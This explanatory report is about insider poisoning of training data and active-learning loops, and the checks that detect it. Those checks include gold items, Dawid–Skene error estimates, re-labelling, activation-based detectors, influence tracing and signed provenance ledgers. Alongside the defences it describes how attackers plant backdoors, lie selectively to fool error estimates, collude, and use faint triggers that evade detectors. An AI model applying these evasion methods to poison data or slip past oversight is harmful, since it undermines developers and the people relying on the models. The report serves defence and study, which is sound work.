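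Holding several accounts also lets one person defeat majority voting. Suppose a project sends each item to three of its 100 accounts, chosen at random. A person with one account cannot outvote two honest labellers, but a person with ten accounts holds at least two of the three votes on about 2.6% of items, or 26 in a batch of 1,000, and can decide those labels.

### Poison Fountain

Some AI workers may want to damage the models their industry builds. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to feed bad training data to the web crawlers that AI companies use to collect text from websites. Futurism repeated a claim, made by a source to another outlet, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If the claim is true, it is evidence of motive, but the method doesn't depend on their jobs, because anyone can put false text on a website without access to a company's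 pool, batches or labels.

According to Futurism, the project could in theory seriously harm AI companies if it grew large enough, but this isn't evidence that it has harmed a model. Other groups have similar aims. A Reddit community about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. This doesn't show that anyone had poisoned a model's training data, because a search summary can pick up a false claim from a web page while answering a question.

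### How much bad labelling is normal?

An insider's false labels arrive among ordinary bad ones, which are very common in some projects. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme for training Google's AI was supposed to use experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what internal documents called "spam", which included gibberish, false information and text written by a chatbot. Futurism summarises these documents, which the business magazine Inc obtained, but does not say what share of contributions were spam.

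Most of the spammers probably wanted to be paid for little effort. But unless someone investigated the motive, the company would also have counted a contributor who wrote false information to damage the model as a spammer in its statistics.

Undisclosed use of chatbots also seems to be common on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said companies had dismissed people for it, and another person shared what they said was their own termination letter. These accounts don't show what share of contractors do it, and they leave out everyone who wasn't caught.

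The companies have some contractors check others' work for chatbot use. An internal document forbids these reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, and requires them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast. They also mustn't tell the contractors they review what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their chatbot use.

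These checks would miss most deliberate preference poisoning. A contractor who picks the worse of two answers may write nothing, so there are no odd words or punctuation to find, and can take a normal amount of time to choose.

Chatbot use can also make majority voting less reliable even when nobody intends harm. If three labellers each err independently 5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If all three copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it errs 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The developers would think they had three human opinions, so they wouldn't know to check the chatbot for faults or tampering.

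Better figures exist for unreliable work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Hershkovitz cites a study by Ahler and colleagues in which 25% to 35% of responses were suspicious or unreliable, and insincere responses more than tripled between 2018 and 2020. The study concerned survey answers, which people may take less seriously than labelling work, and much of the unreliability wasn't malicious. It also predates chatbots such as ChatGPT.

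The background differs enormously between tasks. The table takes error rates from the SageMaker test, from preference comparisons and from the Mechanical Turk study, and shows how much 100 additional false labels would add to the errors in a set of 10,000:

| Background | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 labels | Increase from 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs on SageMaker | 0.9% | 90 | 111% |
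| Preference comparisons | 15% to 28% | 1,500 to 2,800 | 4% to 7% |
| Mechanical Turk survey rate, if every unreliable answer were wrong | 25% to 35% | 2,500 to 3,500 | 3% to 4% |

The last row is a pessimistic illustration, because a person who answers a two-way question at random is right half the time. Even so, 100 false labels would more than double the errors on the photographs but could easily go unnoticed among preference comparisons, where a slightly harder batch of prompts could raise the error rate by just as much.

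The total is also a poor guide to harm, because an insider can concentrate false labels on one topic, while careless errors fall across many. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 items concern one malware family, and honest analysts mislabel 15 of them (5%). If an insider falsifies 100 of the remaining 285, the family's error rate rises to 38%, but the error rate for the whole set rises by only one percentage point.

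Hershkovitz infers from the Mechanical Turk figures that a coordinated group of only 3% to 5% of annotators could significantly alter a model's behaviour. This is an analyst's judgement, not a measurement. The memorandum cites the original paper on FLIP, the label-only backdoor described earlier, which requires access to the entire dataset. Annotators without that access might fail to plant such a backdoor, but a much smaller group could change a reward model's scores for a few answers.

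The memorandum also states that adversaries "increasingly" exploit crowdsourced labelling platforms, and that they are especially hard to detect when they mix accurate labels with false ones. The second claim is plausible and fits the calculations above. The references for the first are academic papers on attacks and on malicious crowd workers, one of them from 2014, so they can't establish a recent increase. The memorandum's warning about AI agents is even more speculative, as its source is a security company's list of predictions for 2026. Companies are giving these programs continuous access to internal data, and Hershkovitz argues that an attacker who compromised one could quietly filter or alter what it collects.

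## Detecting a dishonest labeller or an altered batch

A supervisor can compare a labeller's answers with known answers, other people's answers or a fresh set of labels for the same items. Labelling projects already use these checks to find careless work. The checks also expose a dishonest labeller who lies often and can't tell which answers the supervisor will check. Active learning makes the checks less reliable, and they don't detect clean-label poisoning, so developers also need to check the examples and the model.

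### Gold items

A gold item is an example whose answer the developers already know, mixed into the ordinary work to check the labeller. If a labeller falsifies a share f of labels at random, n gold items expose at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 50 gold items, the probability is 92% if the labeller falsifies 5% of labels and 39% if they falsify 1%. Raising the latter to 95% takes about 300 gold items. The check doesn't catch a labeller who recognises the gold items and answers them honestly.

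Those figures are based on treating one wrong answer as grounds for suspicion, which is too strict. An honest labeller who gets 2% of gold items wrong has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 50. If the supervisor investigates only people with four or more mistakes, about 2% of honest labellers will be investigated. But the chance of catching someone who falsifies 5% of labels, and also makes ordinary mistakes, drops from 92% to 46%.

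Choosing gold items by subject can help more than adding random ones. In the earlier malware example, an insider falsified 100 labels in a family of 300 files, out of 10,000 files. If one analyst labelled everything, 1% of the labels would be false, and 50 random gold items would expose them 39% of the time. Ten gold items from that family would do so 98% of the time, because the insider falsified a third of its labels. But the supervisor doesn't know which family an insider will choose, and covering 30 families at ten items each takes 300 gold items.

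Keeping gold items secret is difficult. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that gold items from a small stock repeat, and that workers then flag them. If developers draw 50 at random each round from a stock of 200, a labeller will on average see 12 or 13 of the first round's gold items again in the second. An active-learning loop normally sends each example to a labeller only once, so a repeat is a strong clue that the example is a gold item. An engineer or project manager with access to the list of gold items can simply look them up.

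Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a gold item must look like ordinary work and have an answer that developers are very certain of. In experiments on the research platform Prolific, gold items that met both conditions were better at revealing how annotators behaved than the usual survey technique, a question that tells people which answer to give.

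The theory covers labellers who earn a bonus for passing the gold-item check and adjust their effort accordingly. The gap between the company's result and the ideal one shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 50 items to 200 reduces the gap by 57%. The analysis concerns people who want full pay for less work, and the bonus won't deter someone who has accepted a larger bribe.

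### Estimating error rates from disagreements

When several people label the same items, a supervisor can estimate how accurate each of them is without knowing any of the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where the true answer may not be available. It uses two sets of unknown numbers:

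- πₖ is the share of items whose true class is k.
- θₘ(k, j) is the probability that labeller m answers j when the true class is k. Together, these probabilities form the labeller's confusion matrix.

The model assumes that labellers err independently once the true class is fixed. It then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the labellers, with steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas:

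1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculate πₖ and θₘ(k, j) from it.
2. For each item i, calculate the probability pᵢ(k) that its true class is k. This is proportional to πₖ multiplied by θₘ(k, j) for every labeller m, where j is the answer that labeller gave.
3. Update the labellers. The new πₖ is the average of pᵢ(k) over all items. The new θₘ(k, j) is the sum of pᵢ(k) over the items that labeller m marked j, divided by the sum over all the items that labeller m marked.
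4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common, labellers A and B are right 95% of the time, and labeller C is right 60% of the time. A marks a file malicious, while B and C mark it benign. A's and B's answers cancel out, so the probability that the file is benign is 60%, which is C's accuracy. A majority vote would simply record "benign". If C were right only 10% of the time, the probability would be 10%, because the method in effect reverses the answers of someone who nearly always lies.

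*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that the procedure is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. With two classes, every set of answers also has a second explanation in which the honest labellers and the liars swap roles. If most labellers are liars, starting from the majority vote leads towards the wrong explanation.

Gold items can fix this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine labels from two language models, and initialised it with 400 human labels. Reference labels like these are essential with only two labellers, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The method also can't detect a fault that both models share, since they would agree and both would look accurate.

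*VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, also fixed the answers to its gold items. But it credited each of its in-house experts with 50 imaginary correct answers, because they had no record on the labelling platform. An employee with 50 such answers in one class could label 20 items of that class wrongly and would still have an estimated accuracy of about 71%. The credit is sensible when staff are honest, but it weakens the check on an insider.

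### How well the method resists deliberate lies

Deliberately false labels test the method differently from careless mistakes. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues added simulated malicious workers to two real datasets in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). In one, about three people had compared each of 8,315 pairs of products, and in the other, about 20 had judged each of 1,000 tweets.

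When the malicious workers lied about everything, Dawid–Skene was among the most resistant methods. But its accuracy, like that of similar methods, eventually fell to zero once malicious workers passed 40% to 50% of the total. All the methods did better with more answers per item.

When malicious workers lied about selected items and told the truth about the rest, Dawid–Skene was one of the worst methods for labelling the selected items. It rated these workers as highly accurate because of their true answers, and so gave their few lies extra weight. A neural network and a modified majority vote resisted the attack better. The modified vote penalises workers who give answers that few others share on disputed items.

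A confusion matrix can hide deliberate mislabelling of one malware family because it averages over a whole class. Suppose an analyst labels 500 malicious files, 30 of them from one spyware family, and normally gets 5% wrong. If the analyst marks all 30 spyware files as benign, their estimated accuracy on malware falls from 95% to about 89%, a score that many honest analysts may also get. A supervisor who compares error rates by family would see a 100% error rate for the spyware family.

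*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a group of 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, although results varied more between runs as saboteurs increased. Weighting votes by past performance did worse than a plain majority vote once saboteurs reached about 30%, so simply giving trusted labellers more votes may reduce accuracy when there are many saboteurs.

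A project can in theory be protected even when most of its labellers are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) assumes that at least a known share of labellers are reliable and make independent errors, while the rest may collude. The project's owners also rate some items themselves, and how many they must rate depends on that share and the accuracy they want, not on the number of labellers. If an attacker has bought many accounts, a small set of labels from people the owners trust could help more than another round of voting.

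### Why active learning weakens these checks

Active learning picks items that are difficult for the model, and people often disagree about the same items. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with groups of human labellers. For photographs of facial expressions, people disagreed on 88% of the images that the classifiers disagreed on, and on 59% of the images that the classifiers agreed on. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were about 84% and 60%. Around 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 photograph, and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement.

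The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 would mean both ranked the images identically. A selected batch therefore contains more disputed items than a random one, but also many that people find easy.

Even a moderate rise in honest labellers' error rate makes a dishonest labeller much harder to detect. Suppose a supervisor compares one labeller with an honest colleague on the same items. The supervisor wants an 80% chance of detecting a labeller who flips 5% of answers at random, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest one. If honest labellers err independently 5% of the time, this takes about 360 shared items. If they err 20% of the time, it takes about 4,200, because honest labellers disagree with each other more often and more of the dishonest labeller's flips happen to correct mistakes.

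Response times need a new baseline too. In an experiment reported with *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of animals that look alike, people took almost a second longer on average to label images chosen by uncertainty sampling than randomly chosen ones. A supervisor who compares response times across projects, or across rounds with different selection rules, could therefore suspect an honest labeller of stalling.

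For gold items, the two conditions from Liu and colleagues now conflict. Difficult items rarely have certain answers, so gold items tend to look easier than the rest of the queue. If a malware analyst's queue is full of borderline adware, a textbook example of ransomware stands out. Developers could reduce this problem by taking gold items from earlier batches after several experts have agreed on the answers. The gold items would still be somewhat easier than the rest, because this method leaves out the items on which the experts disagreed.

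The GLAD model, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, accounts for item difficulty. It sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−αβ), where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the item is. A labeller with α = 2 is right 98% of the time when β = 2 and 73% when β = 0.5. This prevents the supervisor from blaming people who were given hard items. But it can also lead the supervisor to miss an insider who lies only about hard items, because difficulty explains those errors equally well.

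Dawid–Skene is also a poor fit for preference labels and quality ratings, because it assigns each item to one of a few classes, while the quality of a chatbot's answer varies continuously. *AGORA* (2026) shows that the method's estimates then converge on the closest class model rather than the truth, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the error. The method must also estimate K(K − 1) probabilities per labeller for K classes. A ten-point scale requires 90, which is too many to estimate well from someone who rates 100 answers.

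### Random re-labelling

A simpler check is to have someone else re-label a random sample of each batch. If a batch of 1,000 contains 10 false labels, a sample of 100 includes at least one of them about 65% of the time. If the insider continues at the same rate, the chance rises to 88% over two rounds and about 99.5% over five.

| Items re-labelled per batch of 1,000 | 10 false labels, one round | 10 per round, five rounds | 1 false label, one round | 1 per round, five rounds |
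|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 92% | 5% | 23% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.5% | 10% | 41% |
| 200 | 89% | Over 99.9% | 20% | 67% |

The calculation doesn't depend on which items are false, so an insider gains nothing by lying only about one family, as long as the choice of items is random and the insider can't predict it. This is an advantage over a confusion matrix. However, as the right-hand columns show, someone who needs only one or two false labels will probably escape detection.

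Re-labelling can also reveal some batches that someone altered after selection. In one of Mendez's settings, the attacker added a visible trigger to 15 images in a batch of 1,500 and gave them false labels. A random sample of 150 images would include at least one of the 15 about 80% of the time. The person re-labelling the sample would then see a traffic sign with the wrong label, and might also notice the trigger, a white square.

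The arithmetic assumes that the checkers are honest, work independently and always recognise a false label. If they recognise one only 80% of the time, the chance of catching at least one false label in a batch with 10 falls from 65% to about 57%. Two labellers who share answers or use the same chatbot aren't independent.

An error doesn't prove that a labeller is dishonest. Two honest people who each err 5% of the time will disagree, on average, on nine or ten of 100 re-labelled items. One extra disagreement means little until a third person examines it. A practical routine would be to settle the disagreements, check whether they cluster around one account or subject, and then re-label every item that account handled in the batch.

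Developers should do this before retraining, because the new model chooses the next batch. A check that takes 5 rounds to reach 99.5% may be too slow, since most of the rise in attack success in Mendez's main experiment came within 5 to 10 rounds.

Clean-label poisoning passes this check because a second labeller who sees a Rottweiler correctly writes "Rottweiler". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered training people to look for triggers, and their own trigger was visible when enlarged. But a trigger is hard to describe, and an attacker can change its appearance.

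### Looking for unusual examples

Outlier tests measure how far each example lies from others with the same label. They would easily find a bird in a collection of vehicles, an example from Miller and colleagues' 2019 survey. Another test compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, which exposes some false labels. Neither test works well on a clean-label image with faint changes, because it resembles its class and has the right label.

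Two other tests examine the trained neural network's activations, the internal values it computes from each input before picking a class. If training images of trucks with a trigger are labelled "deer", the network may learn to predict "deer" from the trigger instead of from antlers or legs. The activations for these images can then differ from those for real deer, even though the predicted class is the same.

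Activation clustering collects the activations for all training examples with the same label and divides them into two groups. A small, distinct group may be poisoned. This assumes that poisoned examples are the minority, but active learning can make them the majority. In Zhi and colleagues' main test, about 45 of the first 100 selected images were poisoned and belonged to one class. If the other 55 covered the ten classes evenly, poisoned images would outnumber clean ones in that class by about eight to one, and the small group would be the clean one. After ten rounds, poisoned images would still make up about a third of that class's new labels.

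For each class, the spectral signatures method subtracts the average activations h̄ from each example's activations hᵢ and finds the direction v with the greatest variance. It scores each example by ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)² and removes the examples with the highest scores. If a trigger shifts the activations of a share ε of the class by a distance d, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in the direction of the shift.

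That formula shows why small attacks are harder to find. If a class's clean examples have a variance of 1 in the direction of the trigger and 3 in their widest direction, the trigger's direction becomes the widest only when ε(1 − ε)d² exceeds 2. This takes a shift of 6.5 when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 20 when 0.5% is. An active-learning batch is likely to be more varied than a random sample, which raises the threshold further.

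Mendez recommends both methods, with most attention to early rounds, but tests neither. Mendez also proposes tracking activations from round to round to reveal a backdoor that forms slowly, and suggests that small networks may need only light monitoring while larger ones need several layers of checks. These are reasonable ideas for experiments, but they have not been shown to work. Zhi and colleagues likewise propose anomaly detection on the selected examples without testing it.

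According to Miller and colleagues, some detectors don't need the training data. A typical one searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the finished model put many different inputs in the same class. Such detectors could suit an active learning loop in which an insider controls the data records. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues thought that these methods might detect their attack, but that faint triggers could defeat some of them.

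Testing a detector on known attacks can overstate how well it works. Miller and colleagues point out that attackers who know about a defence have often designed attacks that evade it. An engineer on the team probably knows which detector the company uses, though an outsider may not.

### Tracing a bad prediction to its source

If a spyware program passes as benign, developers will want to know which training labels caused the mistake. Influence estimates answer this without retraining the model for every label. For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test input t by approximately:

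(1/n) × gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z and gₜ are the gradients of the loss on z and t, and H is a matrix describing how the average loss over the n training examples curves around the trained parameters. The result is large when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on t. A negative result means that removing z would reduce the error, so z is worth checking.

The method starts from a known error, and a hidden backdoor produces no known error until someone finds the trigger. The formula is also most accurate for simple models that have finished training. Large networks often violate its assumptions, and after a warm start the parameters may still reflect examples that are no longer in the training set.

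Scoring each example by the effect of removing it can miss poisoned examples that come in groups. If 20 examples teach the same backdoor, removing one leaves 19 and changes little, so each gets a low score. The filter that Yang, Xu and Lai tried on preference data also failed against flips chosen for their combined effect.

Developers can test a group of labels together by retraining the model without any of the labels from one person or one round, then comparing it with the original on test data that the suspect didn't help label. If the detection rate for one malware family jumps from 62% to 95% when an analyst's labels are left out, the analyst's work on that family needs checking. Miller and colleagues describe the same test for new data added to a clean set, and here developers apply it to one source at a time.

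Two models trained on identical data usually differ slightly. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 test files in a two-class task, chance alone typically produces an accuracy gap of about 0.17 percentage points, so a gap below about 0.35 points is weak evidence. Removing anyone's labels also leaves less data, so the fair comparison is with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen labels.

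The choice of measure also matters, because a team that drops one selected round might see one measure improve and another worsen even though everyone was honest. In Uy's comparison on correctly labelled telescope data, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) by 1.1 points over random sampling, but lowered the share of gamma rays detected at fixed false-alarm rates by 3 to 9 points.

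Testing 20 labellers and 10 rounds separately takes 30 retrainings, which require little compute for a small malware classifier but a lot for a large language model. A team could instead drop half the labellers at a time and narrow the search in about five steps, but losing half the data may change the model more than the poison does.

Collusion between labellers makes the comparison less reliable. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, roughly 20 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed half the time. If two labellers each contribute 20, removing either labeller's examples leaves enough to keep the backdoor.

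Removing a round's labels also doesn't undo their influence on which examples the model selected for later batches. Developers can't fully replay the loop without the bad round, because a clean model might have selected examples that nobody ever labelled.

### The conflict with novelty

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues raise a more basic objection to anomaly detection, that the examples it flags are often the ones active learning is meant to find. If developers discard them, the model stops learning about new malware, new road conditions or new kinds of abuse. Mendez repeats this argument and calls for methods that separate useful anomalies from malicious ones.

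Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples contains ten poisoned ones, and a detector finds nine of them. If the batch was chosen at random and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples, the developers have about 59 to inspect, of which 15% are poisoned. If the batch was actively selected and the detector wrongly flags 30% of the clean examples, they have 306 to inspect, of which only 3% are poisoned. Discarding all 306 would waste about 30% of the labels they paid for.

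Developers can avoid that waste by quarantining the flagged examples. They hold them out of training until a trusted person has examined them, then release the ones that seem genuine. Quarantine works well against false labels, which a second person can correct, but less well against clean-label poisoning, because a careful expert will confirm the label and release the image. It also delays training on the most useful examples, which matters for a malware detector that gets worse within months.

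During the quarantine, developers can train one model with the flagged examples and one without, and test both on newer data. This shows whether the flagged examples are useful as a group, but a few poisoned examples among 300 useful ones could still plant a backdoor even if the model improves overall.

A randomly chosen control set is a better baseline for the detector than old training data, which makes everything new look suspicious. Each round, trusted people label perhaps 100 examples drawn at random from the pool, so the set contains whatever is now common. If a new malware family makes up 2% of the pool, there is an 87% chance that the set includes at least one example of it. If one appears, developers can treat similar files in the selected batch as a real change in the data.

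The control set also shows how unusual a batch is. Poisoned images were about 90 times as common in Zhi and colleagues' first batch as in the pool, a difference that would be worth investigating even if every label were correct. But rare, genuine examples are over-represented too, because the acquisition function tends to select them. A family that makes up 0.1% of the pool would appear in a control set of 100 only about 10% of the time, so its absence doesn't indicate whether it is poison. The control set can be used to identify batches that need attention, but not to decide which examples to delete.

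Using several acquisition functions can limit how many planted examples enter a batch, and it might also help to detect them. If developers already score the pool with a second model, they could inspect examples that score very high on the main model and low on the second. But clean examples can also score differently on the two models, so this test would flag many of them too.

Varying the selection rule doesn't stop someone from editing the batch after selection. To find those edits, developers have to compare each example with the version that was in the pool when the model scored it.

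## Provenance records, access control and recovery

Developers can compare an example with the version the model scored only if they saved that version at the time. A provenance record shows where each example and label came from and who changed it. With good records, a team can detect forged batches and edits made after selection, and can identify what to discard after an attack. The records don't reveal a false label that an authorised labeller entered in the normal way, so teams also need to limit what one person can do alone.

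### What to record

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a signed, append-only ledger. People can add entries to such a ledger but can't edit or delete old ones. The original data carries a digital signature, and anyone who changes it later signs the new version. In an active-learning loop, the ledger would need roughly these entries:

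| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Intake | Source, upload account, time, and a hash of the file |
| Selection | List of pool examples, model version, acquisition function and settings, random seed, and every example's score |
| Labelling | Labeller's account, original answer, times, version of the instructions, and version of any automated labeller |
| Adjudication and merging | Old and new values, who made each edit, and who approved it |
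| Retraining | Hash of the training set, code version, starting model, random seed, and hash of the finished model |
| Evaluation | Version of the test set, who labelled it, and the results |

The log takes up little space. A 32-byte hash and an 8-byte score for each of 100,000 pool examples come to 4 megabytes a round. The original files take up more, but without them nobody can repeat the selection. The NSA accepts that teams may sometimes need to delete old material, which limits how far back they can check.

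Resizing or cropping an image changes its hash, so without a record of the change, routine processing would look like tampering. The NSA recommends saving the processed image as a new entry that documents the change.

### How hashes and signatures expose an edit

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular piece of data.

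Suppose a data engineer wants to turn a spyware file into a poisoned example after the model has selected it:

1. The file arrives, and the intake system logs its hash, 9c41…, and signs the entry.
2. Model 3 scores the file in round 4. Its entropy of 0.66 puts it in the batch, and the selection log lists it by its hash.
3. An analyst marks it malicious and signs a record containing the label and the hash.
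4. The engineer adds a trigger to the file and changes the label to benign.
5. Before retraining, a program recalculates the hash and gets e07b…. This doesn't match the log, and the analyst never signed the label "benign", so training stops.

The engineer could write the new hash into the log, but would then need to forge two signatures. Someone who held all the keys could rewrite the whole log. To make this detectable, each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. Another team can then detect a rewrite by keeping a copy of the latest hash after each round and comparing it with the log. The NSA wants a ledger in which "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data", and this arrangement achieves that only if the other team is independent.

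Someone other than the engineer must also control the program in step 5. The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate every time a training run opens the database, and stopping to audit all of it if the check fails.

A hash can detect only changes made to a file after the system calculates the hash. If a supplier adds the trigger before intake, the hashes will match in every later round.

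### Re-running the selection

Matching hashes don't prove that the model selected the files in a batch. An insider could leave every file intact but replace ten of the selected files with others, perhaps to send the replacements to a colluding labeller.

To check for this, a colleague loads the logged model, pool and settings, scores the pool again and compares the result with the batch that went to the labellers. Suppose the batch should contain the 1,000 files with the highest entropy, and the lowest entropy among them is 0.61. If ten files in the batch score below 0.30, and ten files that score above 0.61 are missing, someone has changed the batch. The check needs as much computing as the original scoring, but no new labels. Re-scoring a random sample of the batch would take less computing and be as likely to catch an added file as random re-labelling, but it would not find removed files.

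Small differences are normal because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A file just above the cut-off in one run may fall just below it in the next, so only files well away from the cut-off are good evidence of tampering.

Re-running a selection applies the rule recorded in the log, even if someone has tampered with that rule. If an engineer has edited the acquisition function to skip a malware family, the second run will skip it too, unless the colleague uses an independently approved copy of the code. The check also can't detect images that an attacker tuned to score highly before selection, as Zhi and colleagues did, because the second run will give them the same high scores.

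Random choices need extra protection. If a team draws 100 files at random from a pool of 100,000, each file has a 0.1% chance of being included. An insider who can pick the random seed could try 1,000 seeds and have a 63% chance of finding one that includes a particular file, or 3,000 for a 95% chance. The log would still show a valid seed and a matching batch. To prevent this, the team can fix the pool first, then have two people each choose a secret number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are published, they reveal the numbers and add them to make the seed. Neither person can steer the result without the other's help. The same method can protect random assignment and random re-labelling.

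### A genuine record of a false label

Suppose the engineer in the example is honest but the analyst is not. The analyst marks the spyware benign and signs the label. The file's hash matches, a second run selects the same file, and the signature is genuine. The records show no problem because nobody has tampered with anything.

The NSA similarly says that content credentials, signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits, can't alone establish whether the content is true. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so it can't distinguish an analyst from someone who has bought or stolen the analyst's account.

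The record is still useful once someone suspects the label, because it leads to everything else that came from the same account.

### Filtering data by source

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced what they believed was the first filter to use provenance against poisoning. They intended it for networks of sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The filter applies the group-removal test from the previous section to one source at a time, such as a device, user account or software version. If the model trained without a source is more accurate on a set of trusted examples, the filter permanently removes that source before testing the next.

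This requires roughly one retraining per source. An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests data points individually and needs at least one retraining per point.

The first experiments used artificial data with two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Compromised devices sent only poisoned points, and honest devices sent none. The table shows the average accuracy of the final model, with an improved version of RONI for comparison:

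| Devices compromised | Points per device | No defence | Filter by source | Improved RONI | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 50 | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 70 | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 10 | 50.0% | 66.5% | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 30% | 50 | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 70 | 51.0% | 72.8% | 52.2% | 93.0% |

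The filter was much better than RONI when 30% of devices were compromised. At 10%, which is closer to one dishonest labeller among ten, it helped only when each device sent ten data points. With 50 data points per device, it made the model slightly worse than no defence. The filter may be too quick to remove honest sources, since it removes a source whenever the model does even slightly better without it, and on 120 trusted examples a single changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

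The filter's results were inconsistent when half or more of the devices were compromised. It still helped in some tests at 50% or 60%, but in a separate test with 100 points per device it gave no improvement at 50% or above.

The method also needs many trusted examples. In a test with 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned, the filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. In a test on handwritten digits, it came close to perfect detection with 150 trusted examples, but the training set had only 120 examples, so the developers could have trained on the trusted ones instead.

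The assumption that compromised sources send only poison is probably the filter's biggest weakness against an insider who labels data. If 90% of a labeller's answers are correct, removing all of that labeller's answers may lower accuracy, in which case the filter would keep them, including the false ones. The simulated attacks were also meant to damage the model in general, and a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary examples would cause no change that the filter could measure. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

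#### When no data is trusted

A second version of the filter works without a trusted set. It puts half of each source's data into training and half into evaluation. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both halves.

Baracaldo and colleagues used 200 clean points and 30 poisoned ones to show why a suspect source's data must be removed from evaluation as well as training. The true boundary between the classes was at 0, and the poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poison from training moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation half still contained false labels from the same source. When they removed those too, accuracy rose to 93%, and the test correctly identified the source.

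A labeller who helps label the test set could hide damage in the same way. This small simulation was the paper's only test of the second version, but it is a good argument for an evaluation set that the labellers can't access.

### Tracing a failure to the responsible data

NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for methods that trace an attack discovered in a deployed model back to the responsible training examples. The influence estimates and group-removal tests in the previous section can narrow the search. Once developers find one poisoned file, they can use provenance records to check everything else from the same upload account, labeller or round. If they find a false rule in the labelling instructions, the records also let them list every label that people gave while that version was in force.

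Exact hashes aren't enough to group related poisoned samples. In one incident that NIST describes, people submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Each sample would have had its own hash, but upload records or a search for near-duplicates might have grouped them.

Researchers are now using provenance to protect the memory of AI agents, the notes that an agent saves and consults in later tasks. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes three such systems. SMSR rejects unsigned notes and limits the harm from malicious notes with valid signatures by repeatedly leaving out random notes and combining the results. The other two resemble ideas for training data. MemAudit looks for notes responsible for harmful behaviour, partly by comparing what happens with and without them,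 while MEMSHIELD looks for groups of notes that arrive in a burst or come from the same writers. MEMSHIELD's approach might help with colluding labellers, although people who label the same batch on the same day will also look like a burst.

In the memorandum, Hershkovitz calls both forensic attribution and methods for removing poison from a finished model immature and costly. Hershkovitz therefore asks government agencies to require provenance controls during dataset and model development, instead of waiting until deployment.

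### Proving what data a model was trained on

A signed list of training data doesn't prove that the training run used that data. An engineer who controls retraining could sign the correct list and then train on different data.

For a small malware classifier, a colleague can retrain from the signed data and compare the two models. For a large model, the team can save copies at regular intervals during training, and an auditor can repeat only some of the segments between them. If the engineer used altered data in five of 100 segments, an auditor who repeats 20 segments at random has a 68% chance of choosing at least one of the five. The comparison must also allow for ordinary variation between runs, and NIST warns that the randomness of machine learning makes verification difficult.

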